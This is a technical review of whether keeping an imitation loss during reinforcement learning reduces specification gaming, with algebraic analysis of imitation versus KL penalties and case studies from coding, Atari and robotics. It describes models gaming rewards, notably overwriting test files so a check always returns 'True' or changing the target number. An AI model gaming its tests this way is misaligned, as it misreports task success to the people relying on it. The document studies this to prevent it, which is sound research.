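# Persistent imitation losses in reward optimization and their effect on specification gaming

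## The question and what would count as an answer

Developers who train language models, robots and game-playing programs often have both recorded examples of the task done well and a reward, which is a number that an automatic procedure assigns to each attempt. Most language model developers use the two in sequence, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model first learns to imitate the examples, then practices on its own and learns to raise the reward. Developers can instead continue the imitation through the second stage by including a term called a persistent imitation loss in the training objective.

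Rewards are usually imperfect, and a model trained hard on an imperfect reward can learn to collect it without doing the task. This is called specification gaming or, in most papers, reward hacking, and this report uses the two terms interchangeably. The question is whether a persistent imitation loss prevents gaming better than the sequential recipe does.

The same loss could also be useful for reasons unrelated to gaming. It can speed up learning, because examples provide a training signal even when all the model's own attempts fail. It can also preserve skills that the model would otherwise lose during reward optimization. Papers tend to report all of this as better performance, but a method could improve learning speed or retention without changing how much the model games its specification.

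### A coding model and its tests

A model that writes programs produces its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's policy is the rule that determines these probabilities from the text so far. A demonstration is a recorded response by a person or another model, and researchers usually assume that it shows the intended behavior.

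Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes demonstrated responses more probable by minimizing the imitation loss, which is the average of −log π(y|x), where x is the prompt, y the demonstrated response and π the policy. Roboticists call this method behavior cloning. A demonstrated token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on demonstrated tokens with low probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead generates its own complete responses, called rollouts, a procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

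Suppose the designers want correct programs and give reward when a program passes its tests. The test result is the proxy reward, which training uses, and correctness is the true reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both can be measured exactly. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number once. For example, given 3, 5, 7 and a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. One file contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and a second contains the code that checks the answer. The model can rewrite both files.

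The proxy reward is 1 if the test file passes in the form the model returns it. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, and the researchers use it only for evaluation. A model can therefore earn full proxy reward by replacing the check with a line that always returns "True", or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 counts as gaming.

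It was still sensible to reward passing the tests. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behavior and asking what accompanies success. In their traffic simulation, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because, among typical human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Likewise, when people are trying to solve the problem, the programs that pass are mostly correct. Optimization then finds behavior that nobody imagined, and the correlation breaks down. Laidlaw and colleagues base their formal definition of reward hacking on this correlation.

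Tests can also misjudge whether code does what was intended when no exploit is involved. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written patches for a standard coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated grader, even after METR adjusted for their rejecting about a third of the human-written originals. Some of their objections concerned style, but in other cases the patch did not fix the problem or broke other code. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects can be overly strict because their writers meant to check only one particular change.

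In Countdown-Code, a model that hasn't solved the problem can pass only by editing something it should have left alone, so the gap between proxy and true reward is exactly the rate of gaming. In ordinary programming, the gap also includes ordinary bugs that the tests missed. Khalifa and colleagues therefore don't count every program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones as gaming. On standard coding benchmarks, they use a second model to look for signs of an exploit, such as answers copied from the visible tests.

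### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many experiments on language models use one RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the model generates a group of rollouts, and each one's score, its advantage, is its reward relative to the group:

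$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight rollouts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. If one of the two passing rollouts solved the arithmetic and the other overwrote the test file, both get +1.73. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, including Dr.GRPO, which *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on, but they still give both rollouts the same advantage.

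*RePO* (2025) notes that when all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward supplies no learning signal for that prompt. The familiar case is a problem too hard for the model. The same thing happens when all eight rollouts game the tests, so the reward neither reinforces the gaming further nor discourages it. An imitation loss on demonstrations would still have an effect in both cases.

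### Four arrangements

The simplest way to use demonstrations is only for initialization. SFT produces a starting policy, and the RL objective that follows refers to neither the demonstrations nor that policy. Training without an anchor to either is now common in RL work on reasoning. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, mostly trains without one, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the usual argument that an anchor is needlessly conservative when a model must learn long chains of reasoning.

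Designers can instead add a reference penalty. They freeze a copy of the model, often as it stood after SFT, and penalize the policy for moving away from this reference. The penalty is usually the reverse KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, taken over responses that the policy generates. If the policy now gives 0.9 to a token that the reference would have given 0.009, that token adds log 100, or about 4.6, times a weight β to the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives gaming as the reason for the penalty, since a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. The demonstrations influence the penalty only by having shaped the reference, because the penalty never compares the policy with a demonstration.

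A persistent imitation loss keeps the demonstrations in training. Each update combines the reward on fresh rollouts with the SFT loss on a batch of demonstrations, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes several such designs for reasoning models. SRFT optimizes both losses within every batch and balances them using the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. CHORD adjusts the imitation loss's weight during training. If a schedule reduces that weight to zero, the imitation phase becomes a long initialization, so the weight's value matters late in training, when gaming tends to be well established.

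Other designs alternate imitation steps with reward steps, or replay demonstrations from time to time. ReLIFT runs RL, collects the problems that the model rarely solves, fine-tunes on demonstrations for those, and resumes RL. HPT uses imitation on prompts where all rollouts fail and GRPO on the rest. Both rules are natural ways to speed up learning, but they define failure by the proxy reward, which causes trouble when that reward is flawed. Once a model can pass by overwriting the test file, the affected problems count as solved, and imitation stops where the model most needs correcting.

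A pipeline that a paper calls "sequential" can be either of the first two arrangements, and the policy may still be limited in how far it can move. *DeepSeekMath* trained with SFT followed by RL and kept a reference penalty with β = 0.04 throughout. A pipeline with no penalty may still stop before the policy has had time to find the exploit. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), adding a KL penalty affected the true score much as early stopping would have. PPO also keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which in those experiments slowed the drift away from the starting point. A comparison between "sequential" and "persistent" training is therefore hard to interpret without the value of β and the number of steps.

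### What a fair test needs

The cleanest experiment would train two copies of one SFT model on the same flawed reward, with the imitation loss on for only one of them. Hardly anyone who works on reasoning models has done this. The mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues examined are meant to replace the two-stage SFT-then-RL pipeline, so they skip the separate SFT stage. Comparing them with that pipeline therefore changes both the starting point and the presence of the imitation loss. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed stage after good SFT might still help.

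A fair comparison also requires both methods to be implemented and tuned properly. Limozin and colleagues traced much of the reported advantage of mixed methods to faulty baselines. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, silently discarded most of the gradient during SFT in some configurations. Fixing it and a smaller averaging error raised the SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0 on average across their benchmarks. Poorly chosen settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, reduced another team's baseline by about as much. Equal numbers of steps also don't guarantee equal compute, because generating rollouts takes far more compute than processing demonstrations. Limozin and colleagues estimate that SFT followed by a short RL run of 50 steps used little more than half the compute of LUFFY, a mixed method that ran for 500.

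The weights also need tuning on both sides of the comparison. A low gaming rate can be misleading, because any sufficiently strong constraint stops gaming by stopping learning. In one coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a reference penalty eliminated gaming but left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The useful comparison is how much gaming remains at a given level of true reward when each method is run at several weights.

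The reward also has to be one that a model can game, and the model without the imitation loss has to game it. This does not always happen. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models with RL on Countdown-Code, with no SFT beforehand. Six of them never learned the exploit and got better at arithmetic instead, so an imitation loss would have had no gaming to prevent in those six.

For the same reason, higher accuracy under a correct verifier is not evidence that a method reduces gaming. Gaming means earning proxy reward without true reward. If the verifier is always right, the two rewards are identical and the gaming rate is zero for every policy, however it was trained. Mathematics benchmarks that match a final answer come close to this, and most comparisons of joint and sequential training use them. Those comparisons can show that one method learns faster or forgets less, but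 not whether the imitation loss protects against gaming.

The standard way to measure gaming is to score true and proxy performance separately, but the gaming rate depends on the denominator. Suppose one model passes 90 of 100 problems, 10 of them by gaming, and another passes 10, 5 of them by gaming. The second model games in 5% of all attempts and the first in 10%. Among passes, the rates are 50% for the second and 11% for the first. ImpossibleBench, which *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses, avoids the need for a true score by altering the tests to contradict the task, so any pass is evidence of gaming.

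One experiment comes close to meeting these conditions. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a version of Countdown-Code, starting from SFT on a stronger model's demonstrations, and measured proxy and true reward separately. Three SFT-then-RL runs, with penalty weights β of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, all gamed the tests more than 96% of the time. A fourth run kept using the same demonstrations during RL and gamed the tests about 1% of the time. However, the largest β tested was a fifth of the penalty weight that ended gaming in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, which used a different task and model.

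The fourth run, however, used a discriminator instead of an imitation loss. Damani and colleagues trained this second model to tell demonstrations from the policy's own outputs, and multiplied the test result by the discriminator's estimated probability that a response was a demonstration. A rollout that overwrites the test file and looks unlike the demonstrations then loses its reward. Under an ordinary imitation loss, the same rollout would keep its full reward, and only the separate training toward the demonstrated responses would discourage it.

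## What an imitation loss does to a policy that is maximizing reward

Whether an imitation loss prevents gaming depends on its weight and on how much more reward gaming earns than honest work. For a single prompt, a few lines of algebra give the exact answer.

### The objective and its two gradients

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, write the usual combination for language models as the RL objective plus a weight times the SFT objective. For one prompt and possible responses a, this becomes

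$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)+\lambda\sum_a p(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Here r(a) is the expected proxy reward of response a, p(a) is its share of the demonstrations, and λ is the weight. The first sum is the policy's average reward. The second is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is the imitation loss with its sign reversed. The gradient also has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[(r(a)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]$$

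The first part averages over the policy's own rollouts. It raises the probability of responses that score above the current average reward r̄ and lowers the probability of the rest. The second part averages over demonstrations and raises the probability of all of them, whatever their reward. A gaming response that no demonstrator ever gave doesn't appear in the second average. The imitation loss lowers its probability only because probabilities sum to one, so making the demonstrated responses more likely makes other responses less likely overall.

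The size of this indirect effect is easy to find. Suppose the policy gives each response a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. The derivative of J with respect to the score of response a is then π(a)(r(a) − r̄) + λ(p(a) − π(a)). For an undemonstrated response p(a) is zero, which leaves

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r-\lambda\big)$$

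The loss therefore in effect subtracts λ from the response's advantage. Gaming keeps growing as long as its reward exceeds the average by more than λ.

The imitation loss raises the probability of a demonstrated response more strongly as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient that rewards only exact matches with the demonstration, weighted by 1/π, where π is the policy's probability of the demonstrated response. The paper describes this weighting as a defect because it produces very large gradients and overfitting to rare examples. The weighting is also useful when the reward is flawed, because it prevents reward optimization from completely eliminating the demonstrated behavior.

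*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which works with a similar two-part gradient, concludes that SFT and RL can be trained together without intrinsic conflict. The two parts do belong to one objective with one optimum. But when an undemonstrated response scores above average, the reward term pushes its probability up and the imitation term pushes it down. All the protection against gaming comes from this opposition. The imitation term pushes down in the same way on an honest solution that is better than anything the demonstrators wrote.

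### The optimum for one prompt

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot increase J. The derivative of J with respect to π(a), which is r(a) + λp(a)/π(a), must therefore have the same value η for every response the policy uses. Solving for π(a) gives

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,p(a)}{\eta-r(a)}\qquad\text{where } p(a)>0$$

The constant η makes the probabilities sum to one and equals the average reward plus λ. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) derived the same formula while analyzing AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. There, p is a neural network's prior over moves and r is the search's estimate of each move's value. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets the formula by adding to each move's value a bonus that grows as the policy gives the move less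 probability relative to the prior. The optimal policy makes these totals equal across all moves.

Actions with p(a) = 0 need separate treatment, because the formula would always give them zero probability. They receive no bonus, so the derivative for each is just r(a). If this exceeded η, shifting probability to that action would still increase J, so r(a) can be at most η. The action can have positive probability only if r(a) = η. To find the solution, we first set η to the highest reward of any undemonstrated action and sum the formula over the demonstrated ones. If the total is below one, that undemonstrated action gets the remainder. If the total is one or more, η has to be higher, and undemonstrated actions get nothing.

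### An honest action and a gaming action

Suppose a coding model can either attempt the problem honestly or overwrite the tests. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time, so their expected reward is 0.6. Overwriting the tests always earns 1. All the demonstrations are honest attempts.

When η = 1, the optimal policy is honest with probability λ/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5λ, for λ up to 0.4. At λ = 0.1, it is honest 25% of the time and games 75% of the time. At λ ≥ 0.4, it never games. In general, if gaming earns Δ more than honesty, the optimal gaming rate is 1 − λ/Δ when λ is less than Δ and zero otherwise.

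The deduction stops gaming from growing past a rate of 75%. When gaming is rare, the average reward is 0.6 and gaming earns 0.4 more than that, so a deduction of 0.1 doesn't prevent it from growing. As gaming becomes more common, it raises the average reward, which reaches 0.9 at a gaming rate of 75%. Gaming then earns only 0.1 above average, and the deduction cancels that advantage.

A sequential pipeline with no penalty sets λ to zero, which leaves only the average reward. The policy that maximizes it always games, however honest the model was after SFT. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

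With a reverse-KL penalty of weight β toward a reference policy, the optimum has a different form:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. In the example, the penalized optimum multiplies the reference's odds of gaming by e^(0.4/β). If the model after SFT games with probability 0.001, the optimum games about 5% of the time at β = 0.1, where the multiplier is about 55. Halving β to 0.05 raises the multiplier to about 2,980 and the gaming rate to 75%.

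| Weight (λ or β) | Gaming with the imitation loss | Gaming with the reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.3% |

Over much of this range, the reference penalty protects better than imitation at the same weight, so the algebra does not favor imitation in general. The penalty's advantage depends on the reference rarely gaming, and that advantage disappears quickly as β falls. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace many effects of regularization to its strength and the scale of the rewards. They point out that a reverse-KL penalty turns linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001. At that weight, the multiplier in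 the example would be e^400, and the policy would mostly game unless the reference gave gaming a probability below about 10^−174.

The table also shows that the penalized optimum never reaches zero gaming. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the penalized optimum does too. The paper describes this as a safeguard against collapse onto a few actions, but it also means that gaming actions keep some probability.

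### One weight for many prompts

The gap Δ varies between problems. With λ still at 0.4, the optimal policy never games a problem that honest attempts solve 90% of the time, where the gap is 0.1, but it games 56% of the time on one that they solve 10% of the time, where the gap is 0.9. The same weight can therefore remove gaming from most of a training set but leave it on the problems where the model rarely succeeds honestly. The gap narrows as the model improves at the task, so a weight that is too low early in training may be enough later.

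Developers could set λ to 1, which is at least as large as any gap between rewards of 0 and 1. But then no undemonstrated behavior, including legitimate improvements, survives unless the average reward is zero. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed weight of 1 on mathematics problems produced lower reward than RL alone. The deduction may be part of the reason, although their training differed from this simple model in several ways.

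The gap exists because the model cannot always write a passing program. On a prompt that has its own demonstration, the demonstrated program usually passes, so reproducing it gets as much reward as overwriting the tests. The gap is then zero, and any positive λ removes gaming from the optimum. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from training on comparisons between responses. There are three possible responses, a, b and c, and the only data point prefers a to b. The comparison loss is minimized once b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c, even though c is the worst of the three. Adding log π(a) to the objective moves all the probability to a.

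### Forward and reverse KL

The imitation loss and the usual reference penalty measure distance in opposite directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The expression on the left is the forward KL, and the one on the right is the reverse KL. Some papers swap the names, so it is safer to check which distribution the average is taken over. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) explains that the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the demonstrated distribution, which training can't change.

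A policy that imitates honest demonstrations half the time and games half the time has a forward KL from those demonstrations of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Its reverse KL from a reference that never games is infinite. If the reference games with probability 0.001, the reverse KL is 2.8 nats. At a weight of 0.1, the forward KL penalty is 0.07, which is less than the extra 0.2 in reward that the policy gets from gaming. Even at 99% gaming, the forward KL is only 4.6 nats.

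*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that reverse KL, unlike forward KL, penalizes the policy only where it places probability. A policy that has added an exploit to its existing behavior places probability somewhere new, and reverse KL penalizes that directly. Forward KL depends only on how much probability the demonstrated responses still have, so it is better suited to preserving old behavior than to excluding new behavior.

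The one-prompt optimum makes this difference exact. Since η cannot exceed the highest available reward plus λ, every demonstrated response keeps a probability of at least

$$\frac{\lambda\,p(a)}{\lambda+r_{\max}-r(a)}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an imitation weight of λ = 0.1, a demonstrated response keeps at least one eleventh of its frequency in the demonstrations, even if it earns no reward. Any positive weight guarantees some minimum frequency, but gaming disappears only when the weight reaches the gap in reward between gaming and demonstrated responses. A weak imitation loss can therefore retain skills while the policy games most of the time, so evidence that skills were retained doesn't show how much the policy games.

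Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, observed the difference between forward and reverse KL in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics until just before its validation score began to fall, froze that checkpoint as the reference, and continued training with several values of β. After 100 more steps, larger values had sharply reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in validation score, and a value of 1 prevented it by halting progress as well. The reward was answer correctness, so the experiment concerns lost breadth and generalization rather than specification gaming.

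The optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty can strongly favor one solution, even though forward KL is often described as "mass-covering". Suppose two solutions each make up half the demonstrations and earn rewards of 1 and 0.6. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.01, the optimal policy gives the second solution about 1% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that intuitions about minimizing forward KL alone don't carry over to reward maximization with a forward-KL penalty, because the penalty changes the distribution that training aims for. Still, 1% is far more than the roughly 4 × 10^−18 that the second solution would get with a reverse-KL penalty of the same weight toward the same two solutions.

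The infinite reverse KL in the example also has a practical counterpart. A policy cloned from a small set of demonstrations can become almost deterministic, so that any variation is nearly impossible under it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing the average action of a cloned policy at one that reached 60% of optimal performance and shrinking the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded and training became unstable. An imitation loss avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how improbable the policy's own actions are under a reference.

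Reverse KL also depends on the reference model's probabilities for unfamiliar outputs. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that this fails in image and video generation because reward drives the policy into regions where the reference had little training. They replace the penalty with a loss on data, and note that if the reward were left unchanged, the optimum would differ from the exponential one that reverse KL gives. To recover the exponential optimum, they center the reward, divide it by β and apply the function −exp(−x). The transformed reward stays below zero however high the original goes, and at the resulting optimum, actions absent from the data get zero probability at any β. But their practical algorithm omits the transformation and uses normalized advantages, so this theoretical result doesn't cover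 the training they ran.

### The penalty that GRPO applies

The contrast between the two directions is less clear in common software, because developers estimate the reverse KL from sampled rollouts, and a good estimate of its value can still have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the simplest estimator, the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, is placed directly in the loss, its gradient averages to zero. Developers who use that setting may therefore set a penalty weight of 0.1 and, on average, get no penalty.

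GRPO uses a different estimator, whose gradient is also biased. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that when the policy being trained generates the rollouts, this gradient matches that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). GRPO's reference penalty therefore behaves like a loss for imitating the reference, applied to text the policy wrote. In the coding example with unnormalized rewards, β = 0.1 would then permit 75% gaming instead of 5%. When GRPO experiments compare "imitation" with "KL", the two conditions may thus differ less in the direction of the divergence than in whether the policy imitates demonstrations or a frozen model.

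### Reward scale, normalization and decay

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the reward gap between strategies by ten, so λ, the weight on the imitation loss, must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for KL penalties and for Jensen–Shannon penalties, which treat the two distributions symmetrically. Once the reward gap between the best strategy and the runner-up is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. The effect of λ also depends on how the loss is computed. If one program sums the imitation loss over the tokens of a 1,000-token demonstration and another averages it, the same λ gives the loss 1,000 times more weight in the first program.

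GRPO changes the scale of the advantages during training by dividing them by their standard deviation σ. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as replacing β with βσ, and λ likewise becomes λσ. In the coding example, σ is about 0.49 while every attempt is honest, so the normalized gap is 0.82 and the weight needed to exclude gaming roughly doubles. With large groups, λ = 0.4 now leaves gaming at about two thirds instead of eliminating it. As gaming spreads, more rollouts pass, σ falls, and the imitation loss counts for less relative to the reward.

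If the two actions earn fixed scores, the size of the gap between them does not affect the policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two possible answers and large groups, the answer with the higher reward gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small the difference in reward. At β = 0.04, a common default, that is 99.8%. Without the division by σ, the size of the gap matters again.

In the original example, a schedule that lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.1 moves the optimum from no gaming to 75% gaming, and one that lowers λ to zero restores the sequential optimum. AlphaZero's formula has a similar schedule. Grill and colleagues show that the weight on its prior shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of simulated games, so the search relies more on estimated values as it continues. This makes sense for AlphaZero because more search tends to improve the estimates. The same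 reasoning does not justify lowering λ when the model can overwrite a test file, because longer training does not fix that flaw in the reward.

### Where training departs from the optimum

This analysis describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but real runs can stop far from it. A policy-gradient method reinforces only what the model samples. If the model would overwrite the tests in one of every million attempts and training generates 100,000 rollouts, there is about a 10% chance that the exploit appears at all. A sequential run may therefore never learn the exploit, even though its optimal policy always uses it. This is one plausible reason most of the off-the-shelf models that Khalifa and colleagues trained did not learn it.

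For the same reason, an imitation loss can help even when its weight is too small to remove gaming from the optimum. If the two-action policy follows the exact gradient on its softmax scores, the time rare gaming takes to become common is proportional to 1/(0.4 − λ). At a weight of 0.3, this takes about four times as long as with no imitation loss, although the optimum still games 25% of the time. In a run of fixed length, the delay could look like prevention, so experimenters need to check whether gaming is still rising when training stops. A reference penalty limits discovery in a related way. *SAGE* (2026) notes that a reverse-KL penalty keeps exploration within the reference's support, because the optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities and cannot raise a probability of zero.

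The algebra also treats each prompt separately and assumes that every prompt has demonstrations. In practice many RL prompts have none, and a policy that could treat every prompt independently would game the reward freely on those. Demonstrations for other prompts protect them only through the parameters that all prompts share. Huang, Xu and Li give the first-order rule that a training step on one response changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of the two responses' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, raising one response's log-probability raises the other's, and if they are perpendicular, it has no effect.

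Huang, Xu and Li compared the gradients of correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for a set of mathematics problems. Pairs that used the same method had much more strongly aligned gradients than pairs that used different methods, which were weakly or even negatively aligned. Demonstrations of one honest approach may therefore do little to make another more likely. Exploits could have an advantage because honest solutions vary with the problem, while the line that makes a test file always return "True" is the same for every problem. Rewarding that line on one prompt probably makes it more likely on many others. If the demonstrations contained the exploit, the imitation loss would add to this advantage by raising the exploit's probability too.

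## Demonstrations in reinforcement learning for games and robots

Researchers in robotics and game playing combined imitation losses with reward years before this became common for language models. Their main problem was exploration. A robot arm that moves at random almost never picks up a block, so it learns almost nothing from a reward for stacking blocks. Demonstrations can lead it to the reward. In most of these studies the reward described the task correctly, so the results are much more informative about learning speed than about specification gaming.

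### A permanent margin loss in Atari games

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced DQfD, a program that learns Atari games. For each state s and action a it learns a value Q(s,a), which is the future reward it expects after taking that action, and it usually takes the action with the highest value. One part of the training makes these values agree with the rewards that follow. In states taken from human play, another part adds a margin loss:

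$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the human's action, and ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the human's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss is zero once the human's action leads by at least 0.8. DQfD trains on demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates and then starts to play. It never deletes the demonstrations from its memory, and the margin loss on them keeps its full weight.

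A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded demonstration steps per game. Over its first million training steps, DQfD outscored a similar program without demonstrations in 41 games, and the other program needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. But when we compare each program's best stretch of training, the one without demonstrations scored higher in 22 of the 42 games.

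| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD without the margin loss in two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. The program started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. But they also removed the loss from pretraining, where it matters a great deal because without it the values of actions the human never tried can be arbitrarily wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much keeping the loss after pretraining helped.

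In Road Runner, the game most relevant to specification gaming, programs typically reach superhuman scores with an exploit that looks very different from human play, according to Hester and colleagues. DQfD's demonstrations contained only human play, yet its final score was two and a half times that of the best demonstration and close to that of the program without demonstrations. Hester and colleagues don't report whether DQfD used the exploit, but the scores suggest it did. If so, a permanent imitation loss failed to prevent it. One likely reason is that the loss applies only in recorded states, and Road Runner had the fewest of any game.

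*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) separates proxy and true reward more clearly. Its agents also train with DQfD, but their reward comes from a learned model, so the game's score can serve as the true reward. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, new agents trained against a frozen reward model learned to raise the predicted reward while their real scores fell. Telling whether DQfD's margin loss slowed this down would require a matched run without it.

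### A cloning loss that the critic can switch off

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot arm to stack up to six blocks, using 100 demonstrations they recorded in virtual reality. They trained two networks, an actor that chooses the arm's movement and a critic that estimates Q. Their cloning loss is the squared distance between the actor's movement and the demonstrator's, ‖π(s) − a‖². Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated movement under a normal distribution centered on the actor's choice, so it is equivalent to the usual imitation loss.

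Used directly, this loss stops the actor from becoming much better than its demonstrators. Nair and colleagues therefore added a Q-filter, which applies the loss in a demonstrated state only when

$$Q(s,a_{\text{demo}})>Q(s,\pi(s))$$

If the critic expects more reward from the actor's own movement, the actor doesn't have to imitate the demonstrator there.

The full method reached a 99% success rate on three blocks with a reward only for a finished tower, and 91% on four blocks with a reward for each block in place. Cloning followed by ordinary RL reached 1% and 0% on the same tasks. This gap is weaker evidence for persistence than it appears, because cloning had trained only the actor in the sequential baseline, and updates from the untrained critic destroyed the actor's weights in the first epoch. Nair and colleagues also tried training the critic on stored data first, but that failed too.

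The more informative ablation removes only the cloning loss and keeps the demonstrations in the memory that both networks learn from. With three blocks, learning took about twice as long. With four, success fell from 91% to 0%, though each method had only two runs. The robot placed one more block and then paused, because reaching for the next one risked knocking over blocks already earning reward.

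The pausing robot was stuck below the maximum reward. Its behavior resembles specification gaming because it collected reward without finishing the task, but a finished tower would have earned more, so the intended outcome still had the highest reward. The cloning loss helped the robot earn more reward. To prevent gaming, the loss would have to make a policy give up reward it could otherwise get.

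### An imitation weight that fades

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and turn a pen, with 25 demonstrations per task. The pen demonstrations came from a program trained with RL, because people found the task hard to demonstrate without a sense of touch.

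Their method, DAPG, starts with behavior cloning and then adds an imitation term to the policy gradient:

$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi}\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)+\sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_D}\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\,w_k,\qquad w_k=\lambda_0\lambda_1^k\max A$$

The first sum runs over the policy's own experience, ρ_π, and the second over the demonstrations, ρ_D. A is the advantage and k counts training iterations. With λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95, the fading factor halves about every 14 iterations. Training took 30 to 55 iterations to reach a 90% success rate on the four tasks, and by then the factor had fallen to 21% to 6% of its starting value.

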